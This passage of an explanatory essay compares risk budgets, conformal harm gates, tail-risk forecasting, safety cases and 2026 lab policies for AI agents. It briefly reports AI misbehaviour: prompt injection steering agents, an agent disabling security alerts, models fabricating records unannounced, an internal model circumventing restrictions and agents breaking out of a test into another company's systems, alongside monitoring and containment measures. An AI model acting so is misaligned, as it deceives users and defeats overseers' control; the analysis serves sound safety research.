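Mohammadi ran the simulation 300 times. With only individual checks, the fleet exceeded the company's limit in every run, by a factor of 2.4 on average, and a fleet of 1,000 agents exceeded it by a factor of 48. With correct prices, the shared budget kept all 300 runs within the limit by letting through only 14% of the orders in the rush. Ordinary orders afterwards had to wait for the budget to refill. When a person could approve a limited number of extra orders, 93% of those later orders went through, but exposure rose by $75,000. Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach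 the limit. When losses were reported late, they reached 2.2 times the limit.

*Insuring Every Action* describes a scheme in which an agent's actions draw on a limited reserve. For each action, software deducts a cautious estimate of the extra loss from acting instead of taking a fixed safe alternative, under a contract agreed beforehand. It deducts nothing for reading data, adding records or making small payments. If the remaining reserve cannot cover an action, the system substitutes the safe alternative or refers the action to a person. For example, instead of deleting a database table, it logs a description of the proposed deletion, and instead of issuing a large refund, it drafts one for human approval.

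*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves that, with a stated probability, the true risk cost of all the actions carried out stays within the starting reserve. The proof assumes that, with the same probability, the estimated prices are high enough for every action at once.

That is a demanding assumption. *Insuring Every Action* divides the permitted chance of error equally among the actions. For 95% confidence over 100 actions, the total is 5%, so each action may have only a 0.05% chance of costing more than its price. The developer therefore has to know how bad the worst 1 in 2,000 results of each action would be. Estimating this from past cases alone, without assuming anything about how losses are distributed, takes at least 1,999 comparable cases.

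In a small live test, the scheme's gate prevented all the loss in all 30 runs when the reserve was set to a tight 500 units. Three language models each did two clean-up tasks on a real database, five times per task. In one task, a tempting mistake was to delete a table that looked unused but wasn't.

### Limits on a whole episode

Assessing the risk of each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps, such as when an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the limit on the whole episode. An episode counts as harmful if any event from a written list occurs before the agent stops, even if the agent later repairs the damage. The developers write the list, which in the paper's tests covers private data, money, irreversible actions, messages and security.

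A simple program scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, using features such as whether private data would reach an outside recipient. If the score is above a threshold, the system stops the agent before the action and hands control to a person or a sandbox. The developers set the threshold with conformal risk control, a method that uses past cases to limit the average loss in future ones. They replay n recorded episodes at each possible threshold and count those in which a listed harm occurred before the stop. They then choose the most permissive threshold for which

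(harmful episodes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget.

The added 1 counts the next episode as harmful, the worst case. With 492 recorded episodes and a budget of 5%, the chosen threshold may let harm through in at most 23 of them.

The method guarantees that the expected rate of listed harm stays within the budget. It assumes that recorded and future episodes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A new kind of attack or an updated model could break this assumption. Even when it holds, a particular month can exceed the budget, because the guarantee applies only to the average.

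With n recorded episodes, the smallest budget the conformal method can support is 1/(n + 1), so 300 episodes without harm could support a limit of 0.33%. The upper confidence bound for the same record is 1%. The bound is higher because it limits how often a bad agent gets through by luck, whereas the conformal guarantee averages over lucky and unlucky samples.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers can plant instructions in the text that tools return. They used 984 recorded episodes from each of two mid-sized Qwen models and repeatedly split them into calibration and test halves. Without a gate, 13.3% of episodes from the older model and 22.5% from the newer one contained a listed harm. Under a 5% budget, the average rates fell to 3.5% and 4.1%. But the gate intervened in about half of the older model's episodes and in over 99% of the newer model's,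 so the newer model completed almost nothing on its own.

It made a large difference whether harm was counted by step or by episode. When Yu and colleagues set the older model's threshold by the share of harmful steps, the measured rate was 2.7%, well within a 5% budget, but harm still occurred in 13.3% of episodes, the same as without a gate. G-CARB also limits the scorer to earlier records that connect to the proposed action. On AgentDojo, this worked only about as well as showing it the same number of random records.

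*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also sets one budget for a whole workflow, but each step uses up part of it. For each proposed step, the system samples several possible outputs. Written rules and a semantic scorer give each output a risk score, and the system takes a weighted average of only the highest scores. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system undoes the step and tries another action. After about three failed retries, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the workflow.

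On a benchmark of attacks against agents, this defence lowered the average success rate of malicious instructions in the user's prompt from 77% to 45% across four models. For instructions hidden in material the agent retrieves, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. Performance without attacks stayed about the same. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, prompt attacks succeeded 79% of the time, so the defence no longer helped.

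The rule limits the estimated risk of a step, which can differ from the true risk. If the system draws 20 samples, an outcome with a 1% chance will be missing from all of them 82% of the time. That outcome then doesn't count against the budget, however harmful it would be.

### When the price is wrong

Mohammadi distinguishes a limit on charges from a limit on real losses. The account can keep total charges within the budget if it identifies each agent correctly, all copies of the account match, repeated messages don't change a charge, and trusted tool descriptions supply the amounts to charge. Keeping real losses within the budget also requires those amounts to be accurate.

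In the simulation, when the charge was set at half its true value, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs and the account showed no sign of trouble. When the charge was set at four times its true value, 95% of the proposed purchases by value were blocked, which somebody would soon notice. A developer who is unsure of the right charge should therefore err on the high side.

Prices are especially likely to be wrong when many losses have the same cause. Suppose the price alert in the worked example comes just before a supplier collapses, and the company recovers only 25% of its $470,000 in orders. It loses $352,500, over $100,000 more than its limit, but the account still shows $5,600 unspent. When Mohammadi simulated a shared event that cut recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising prices during the rush helped only if the software detected the problem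 almost immediately.

Such shared causes are common, at least in benchmarks. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs, some of which contained planted instructions. On average, a single planted instruction led agents to take the same external action in 84% of the runs where they encountered it, even though their tasks differed.

An agent can also exploit differences in how a contract prices actions with similar effects. An early version of the contract in *Insuring Every Action* charged 675 units for a $500 refund, which the gate refused, but charged nothing for ten $50 coupons, which went through. The revised contract adds up all the payments to a customer over a period before pricing them. Chen proves that splitting an action doesn't lower the total charge if the contract counts all the pieces together. The proof doesn't cover pieces that the agent spreads across accounts or companies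 that the contract treats separately.

Prices may also leave out some harms. Yu and colleagues detect leaked data partly by looking for exact copies of planted markers, so their count could miss a leak that the agent had paraphrased. They have not checked the count against human judgements. The 3.5% and 4.1% are therefore rates of detected harm.

### Averaging small failures against an irreversible one

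The main objection to an allowance is that it treats failures as interchangeable, even when some do lasting harm. If nobody could log in to Google's example game for ten minutes, the outage would use about a quarter of a 43-minute budget, and so would a ten-minute fault that permanently deleted every player's account. In both cases, the sample policy would require a postmortem but allow the next release to go out on schedule if the budget was otherwise unspent.

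Charging more for worse actions answers only part of this objection, because a large enough budget can cover any finite charge. *Insuring Every Action* shows this in a second database test that replayed 360 recorded runs with different reserves. With a reserve of 6,250 units, no run carried out the destructive action, and the average loss was $227. With 6,500 units, the reserve could cover the action, and 53% of runs carried it out. The average loss rose to $947, not far below the $1,075 with no gate.

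Refilling the budget creates a further problem because harm can be spread over time. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, resetting the budget each period let through 72% of a campaign paced over three periods.

Defenders can reply that different severities need separate budgets. Mohammadi suggests something close to this for losses such as money, leaked data and downtime, which have no common unit. The developer of the coding agent could apply the idea to severity and allow nothing at the top level:

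| Severity | Example | Allowance in 30 days | When the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A faulty edit that an engineer reverts in minutes | 1% of tasks | The developer stops adding features and works on reliability |
| Serious but recoverable | An internal tool goes down for an hour | Two incidents | Human approval returns for that kind of change |
| Irreversible | The agent deletes data that nobody can restore | None | Human approval returns for every change |

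The numbers are illustrative. Under this arrangement, a month of careful editing does not give the agent permission to destroy a database. The objection holds for the worst outcomes, so the allowance covers only failures that people can repair, where averaging does little harm.

A zero allowance has to block an action before it happens, because reinstating human approval after a deletion doesn't restore the data. The software should therefore refuse any action in the top row unless a person approves it, however much budget remains. This requires the software to recognise the action. In another stress test in *Insuring Every Action*, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The software counted the command as an ordinary external action, at 230 units instead of 1,000, so a budget of 500 let it through. The revised contract prevents this error by reading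 the command itself before assigning units. A harmful action that looks routine even on inspection would still draw on one of the lower budgets.

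## The case for a limit on the estimated probability of harm

People affected by an AI system care about the harm it does, and test results and operating charges matter to them only as signs of that harm. A developer can set a limit on the harm itself, rather than on those signs, by stating how likely and how severe it may be.

For the coding agent, the limit might be a 1% chance per year of a loss of $1 million or more to any customer. If the company then sells the agent to ten times as many customers, the chance of such a loss rises and the agent may no longer qualify. Its result under a rule of "none in 300 episodes" would not change. A limit on harm also accounts for the systems around the agent. For example, better backups lower the chance of a permanent loss, even if the agent sends just as many bad commands.

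Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds let a developer compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Without a common unit, a company may tolerate ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without noticing. A limit on harm also leaves the developer free to choose its safeguards, so a regulator does not have to guess which ones will still work in five years.

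### Limits in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each way an aircraft could fail, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

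Koessler and colleagues trace the figure to guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988). The rule itself, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, gives no number and requires only that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable".

Nobody can fly a new aircraft design for long enough to observe so low a crash rate, so engineers calculate it from parts that fail often enough to measure. Suppose two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. The chance of a crash is then one in 10 billion per hour. The FAA circular tells designers to assume that a first failure will lead to others on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. Calculating the risk this way is harder for a coding agent. If a second copy of the same model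 reviews the agent's commands, it may well make the same mistakes, and multiplying the two error rates would understate the risk.

A binding US rule, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, allows an operator to start a rocket flight only if all risks to the public meet its criteria, one of which limits the expected number of casualties. The 2019 text of an older launch rule, reproduced by LegalFix, set a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch for debris, toxic release and blast combined. According to Koessler and colleagues, the three hazards previously had separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each, so merging them left the total about the same. Anyone setting a limit on AI risk would likewise have to specify which dangers it covers, because a limit that is strict for all cyberattacks combined would be lax if it applied to only one kind.

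An expected number of casualties averages over severity, as does the expected harm of the two versions of the coding agent, so the launch rules also include other limits. The FAA's *AC 450.101-1* describes a limit on individual risk, the probability that a particular person becomes a casualty. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes how operators can meet separate requirements for events with especially bad consequences.

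Some nuclear regulators account for this concern in the limits they set. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. UK nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1 million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

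These precedents are less useful to an AI regulator for disasters than for single deaths. Many regulators accept the same yearly risk of death to an individual, one in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues describe a direct and an indirect way to use a risk threshold. Used directly, the threshold works much as it does for a rocket launch. If the estimated risk of releasing a model exceeds the limit, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it.

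A developer can use the risk threshold indirectly, to decide what to test for. Suppose a release may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by at most 0.1 percentage points. Analysts trace the steps from a model's advice to an attack and estimate how capable the model would have to be to raise the chance by that much. That level becomes the capability threshold. They also work out which safeguards would keep the risk from a more capable model within the limit. When the model is ready, the developer only has to test its abilities, which is much easier than estimating its effect on the world.

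The main objection to direct use is that the estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody has a good understanding of why models fail. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A limit also gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to defend when there is this much room for judgement. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors each judge one step towards a biological attack, such as acquiring the material or releasing it, so that none of them controls the final figure.

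Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to foresee or be responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can define which harms count, and that limits make most sense where a single event could do large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held accountable instead. Critics also point out that setting a limit would require someone to put a value on a human life, although companies already do so implicitly whenever they release a model.

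Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. A developer whose risk estimate is above the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the estimate would not block the release by itself. The launch rule is much stricter, because it forbids the flight when the estimate is above the limit.

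By 2026, capability thresholds were still the usual criterion. Ziosi and colleagues object that these mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect how likely it is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to add a safety margin to their thresholds, for example to allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities or users who get around its safeguards. Developers often omit this margin. They also rarely say how they combine risks, so a company could judge the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation acceptable separately without ever assessing the total.

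### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

If criminals can already carry out an attack without a model, withholding the model does not remove the danger. For such existing dangers, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk at some baseline. They want developers to state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

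The dispute is about which baseline to use. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. This choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack was 1% before capable models existed, and each new model adds half a percentage point. If the limit is an increase of one percentage point and the developer compares each model with the one before, every release passes, even though the chance reaches 3.5% after five releases. The third release would have failed if the developer had compared it with the original 1%.

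The problem gets worse if a developer may include its rivals' expected models in the baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company can then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

European transport regulators also use a relative standard, under which a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. This is easier to apply to trains than to AI, because the existing risk from trains is fairly stable and well measured. An AI regulator could stop the baseline from drifting by fixing it at a certain date, but risk relative to that baseline would get harder to estimate every year, because nobody can observe what the world would have been like without the later models.

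Whether the limit applies to risk per task or to total risk also matters. Human engineers also delete databases by accident, so they are a natural baseline for the coding agent. An agent that does this half as often per task lowers the marginal risk per task, but if it also does ten times as many tasks, the company will lose five times as many databases.

### Estimating a probability that nobody has observed

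When there are no past cases of a disaster to count, analysts often break it into steps. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues (2025) that starts with a representative scenario, such as a criminal group using AI to send ransomware to small firms. Analysts estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, use test results and other indicators to judge how much AI would help, and combine these estimates into an overall risk. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk. Where data are missing, analysts may have to rely on expert judgement.

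This approach assumes that the analysts have thought of the important scenarios and understand how the steps depend on one another. Errors in the steps also multiply, so if a scenario has four steps and the experts put the chance of each at a third of its true value, the final estimate is 81 times too low.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* takes a different approach, which needs no scenario but does need a way to measure how close the model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* works as follows:

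- For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be one in a million even if the model never shows the behaviour during the test.
- Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
- Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

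The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 coding tasks has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a destructive command and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 tasks is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

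The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. Across four Claude models, the straight-line forecast was wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test results, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

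The errors varied widely around the average. The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a developer would care about harmful instructions in any wording. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled many responses to each query and checked them for a revealing keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The test and deployment queries always came from the same source, so the researchers did not test how well the method works when the kind of query changes.

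Even then, the forecast can fail badly if the test misses a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that appears once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, but a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. The line then describes only the common prompts. The forecast can also be too low if the true tail curves upwards instead of following the line. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models Schwarzer and Niekum tested.

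They then tried changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", used the test to forecast the deployment result, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the rare, especially effective attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model had not trained on, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

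The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without falling into rare traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as from training the agent to perform better. Adding a statistical correction to both methods raised the factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

A model can become easier to forecast partly by becoming more likely to cause harm. This happened in an early version of the password experiment, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum fixed this by blocking the part of each update that would directly raise a risk score, and the highest probability of a leak then fell sharply. They have tested this training only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and mostly on artificial tasks. The training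 also requires measuring risk on a deployment-sized set of tasks, so it is most useful to a developer that will need many forecasts later.

A developer can also make rare failures easier to observe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately less safe version of a model and correct for the change. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Each estimate applies to a single query, and even a harmless rewording of the query can change it by orders of magnitude.

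### Two estimates on opposite sides of the limit

Suppose the company will let the coding agent work without approval only if the riskiest of its next 100,000 tasks has less than a 1% chance of producing a destructive command. Two engineers have the same results from 1,000 test tasks. One extends the straight line, as above, and the other draws a log-normal curve through the same two measured points.

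| Riskiest task among | Straight line | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The first engineer's forecast blocks the rollout and the second's allows it. The chemical and biological tests support the first forecast, because the log-normal curve usually gave too low a figure. But the straight line also gave too low a figure for every model on the toxic prompts, so the true figure could be well above 1.7%. Ten times as much testing might not show which curve is more accurate, because the two would still differ by a factor of only 1.6.

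A cautious company could act on the higher estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest adding a margin to the forecast or comparing a confidence bound with the limit, and Koessler and colleagues favour larger margins for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. Such caution is reasonable for a destructive command, but the margin may have to be very large. To allow for a 50-fold error, the company would need a forecast below 0.02% to satisfy a 1% limit, and perhaps few useful agents would pass.

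The company should also name its forecasting methods and safety margin before testing, for example "the higher of these two forecasts, multiplied by ten". Otherwise, a critic could block almost any release by proposing a bad enough scenario, or a developer could leave out a scenario that would block it. The estimate may still be wrong, but fixing the rule in advance prevents anyone from choosing the more convenient forecast after seeing both.

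The company could instead use the estimate to design the test and base its decision on the count of severe outcomes. This resembles the indirect use of risk thresholds. If the forecasts suggest that the danger comes mainly from vague requests to "clean up" old files, the test team can put more of those tasks into the 300 stress episodes. The company can also keep requiring human approval for deletions while the agent does other work alone.

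An estimate can help set the number of episodes. Suppose the company will accept one destructive command in 100,000 ordinary tasks and estimates that stress episodes make such a command 1,000 times as likely. The agent's rate under stress then has to be below 1 in 100, which 300 stress episodes without a destructive command can show at 95% confidence. Both engineers can check that result without agreeing on a curve.

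The test still depends on the estimated factor of 1,000. If stress episodes make a destructive command only 100 times as likely, the same clean record supports a limit of only 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks. At 10,000 tasks a month, the agent could then send a destructive command as often as once a month, instead of once every ten months.

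## The case for capability thresholds and safety cases, and how they held in 2026

The leading developers mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds, such as the ability to find unknown security flaws without help. When a model crosses a threshold, company staff judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has begun to set out that judgement in safety cases.

### Why developers prefer judgement to a number

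The harms that worry developers most are too rare to count in a trial. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In a trial, a developer can count only the smaller mistakes that lead to such an event, and only if it knows which ones they are. Capabilities are easier to test for, and a developer can do so before anyone gets hurt. If a model can't find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, even with good tools and many attempts, it probably can't carry out attacks that depend on them.

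Failures also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one that few people would have predicted. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

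A system can also stay within a numerical limit and still be dangerous in ways the limit doesn't measure. The coding agent could pass its 300 episodes and still help a criminal write ransomware, because those episodes test only for accidents. The severity definition may also leave out some accidents. OpenAI runs auditor agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave, adjusting their attempts as they go, and these have caught models making up replacement records without telling the user. The coding agent's budget covers only lost data, exposed passwords and changes outside the project, so an agent could forge records in every episode and pass. A developer with discretion can act on such a finding at once, whereas under a strict budget the agent passes and the team corrects the definition for the next trial.

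### How a safety case works

A safety case brings different kinds of evidence together in one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. The team behind the coding agent might argue that unsupervised work on internal tools will not permanently destroy the company's data, for these reasons:

- The agent rarely tries to delete anything important. The evidence is 300 clean stress episodes.
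- If it does try, its permissions stop it. The evidence is a test in which engineers told the agent to delete protected data and it could not.
- If the permissions fail, the company can restore the data. The evidence is a monthly drill in which staff rebuild a database from backups.

The clean record is now one piece of evidence among several, and a reviewer can challenge any step of the argument. For example, a reviewer could point out that if the same password protects the database and the backups, an agent that obtains it can defeat both later protections.

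A safety case still needs a limit on acceptable risk that is set separately. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Even with a convincing case that the agent will destroy a database only once in ten years, the company still has to decide whether it should accept that.

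### From a test result to a release

OpenAI (2026) published a second policy in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the new policy is titled, and the older one, a finding leads to a decision roughly as follows:

1. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm and set capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, the upper threshold, called Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.
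2. Before deployment, the model takes automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold.
3. A high score doesn't settle the matter. Experts may attack the model or run longer tests, and OpenAI then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".
4. A model above the lower threshold, called High, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model above the Critical threshold also needs them during development.
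5. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. According to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, the committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria.

The test scores in the second step are limits fixed in advance, but they apply to ability, not harm. For harm, OpenAI estimates probability and severity in several areas and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", for which it publishes no figure. It gives a severity figure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but no probability.

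OpenAI also presents this document as its public summary for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it seems to read the code as allowing a developer to accept risk without stating a maximum probability or number of severe outcomes. As an example of the safety margin that the code requires, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. That is a cautious way to classify a model, but it does not specify how much harm is tolerable afterwards.

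Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar arrangements in 2025. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from that year, Anthropic planned to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. When a Google DeepMind model reached an alert threshold, a warning level in capability tests, the company prepared a response plan for approval by bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

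*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. How these conditions work in practice depends largely on who decides what "insufficient" and "acceptable" mean, and at all three companies the company's own leadership mainly decided. OpenAI's 2026 policy still lacked the numerical limit on risk that Campos and colleagues had found missing in 2025.

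### Safety cases for training

These policies concentrate on release, but a model can do damage while its developer is still training it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Indian Express reports that they cover three kinds of protection:

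- **Alignment.** Developers clean up training tasks so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. They also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, with specific blocking thresholds.
- **Containment.** Developers use versions of the model still in training to attack the sandboxes that will hold it, and fix any gaps.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run. Developers keep the agents' records in storage that nobody can edit.

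Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists further requirements from the guidelines. Staff must record any dissent before a run starts, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run. More serious misalignment incidents must go to more senior people.

A blocking threshold could work as a risk budget. For example, a developer could decide that a run may not continue if the model recognises more than 5% of its tests as tests. Two people with the same results would then agree on whether the run must stop. But neither the Indian Express nor Mowshowitz gives a value for any of OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

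### A review before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust the model's alignment. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

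Internal deployment gives the model access to the internet, company Slack channels and source code, so a mistake can directly affect OpenAI's systems. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work. External deployment brings many more users, including some who want to cause harm. OpenAI adds safety tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during internal use.

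This order of stages resembles the coding agent's path from supervised to unsupervised work. But OpenAI's published rules have two gaps when compared with the five parts of a written budget.

| Part of a risk budget | OpenAI's published rules |
|---|---|
| Severity definition | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
| Unit of exposure | None |
| Permitted number | None; the remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels" |
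| Step it unlocks | Internal deployment, then external deployment |
| Consequence of a breach | OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds enough safeguards |

OpenAI publishes some precise numbers, but they mostly concern how quickly it responds. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary and nobody can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This comes close to a risk budget because it permits no unresolved alerts after that time and fixes the consequence. However, the rule covers training and evaluations and doesn't set how much evidence a model needs for release.

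### What decided the pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The exception applies when Anthropic has a close rival, which is also when it has the most to lose by pausing. OpenAI had already allowed itself some flexibility of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase.

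OpenAI used its discretion cautiously that summer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes how the company took an internal model offline to build new safeguards after the model had circumvented restrictions. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and an OpenAI employee called it "a well loved system" whose removal slowed the company's own work. OpenAI's published policies did not specify how many such incidents would require the model's removal.

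Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold before OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model, Astra. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Part of the reason was a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

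Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that the pause will keep people from proceeding with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. A limit should work this way, because the date when work resumes depends on meeting the standard. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that some Astra training continued because it already met the new standards, and that OpenAI was still rewriting its framework. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" for the largest run but did not say how much.

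On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and set out the safeguards that this level required. OpenAI released the model the same month. A threshold written in advance therefore helped to start the pause, but discretion largely determined how far the pause reached and when it ended. The halt rule made this almost inevitable, because a halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies a standard, which it chooses itself.

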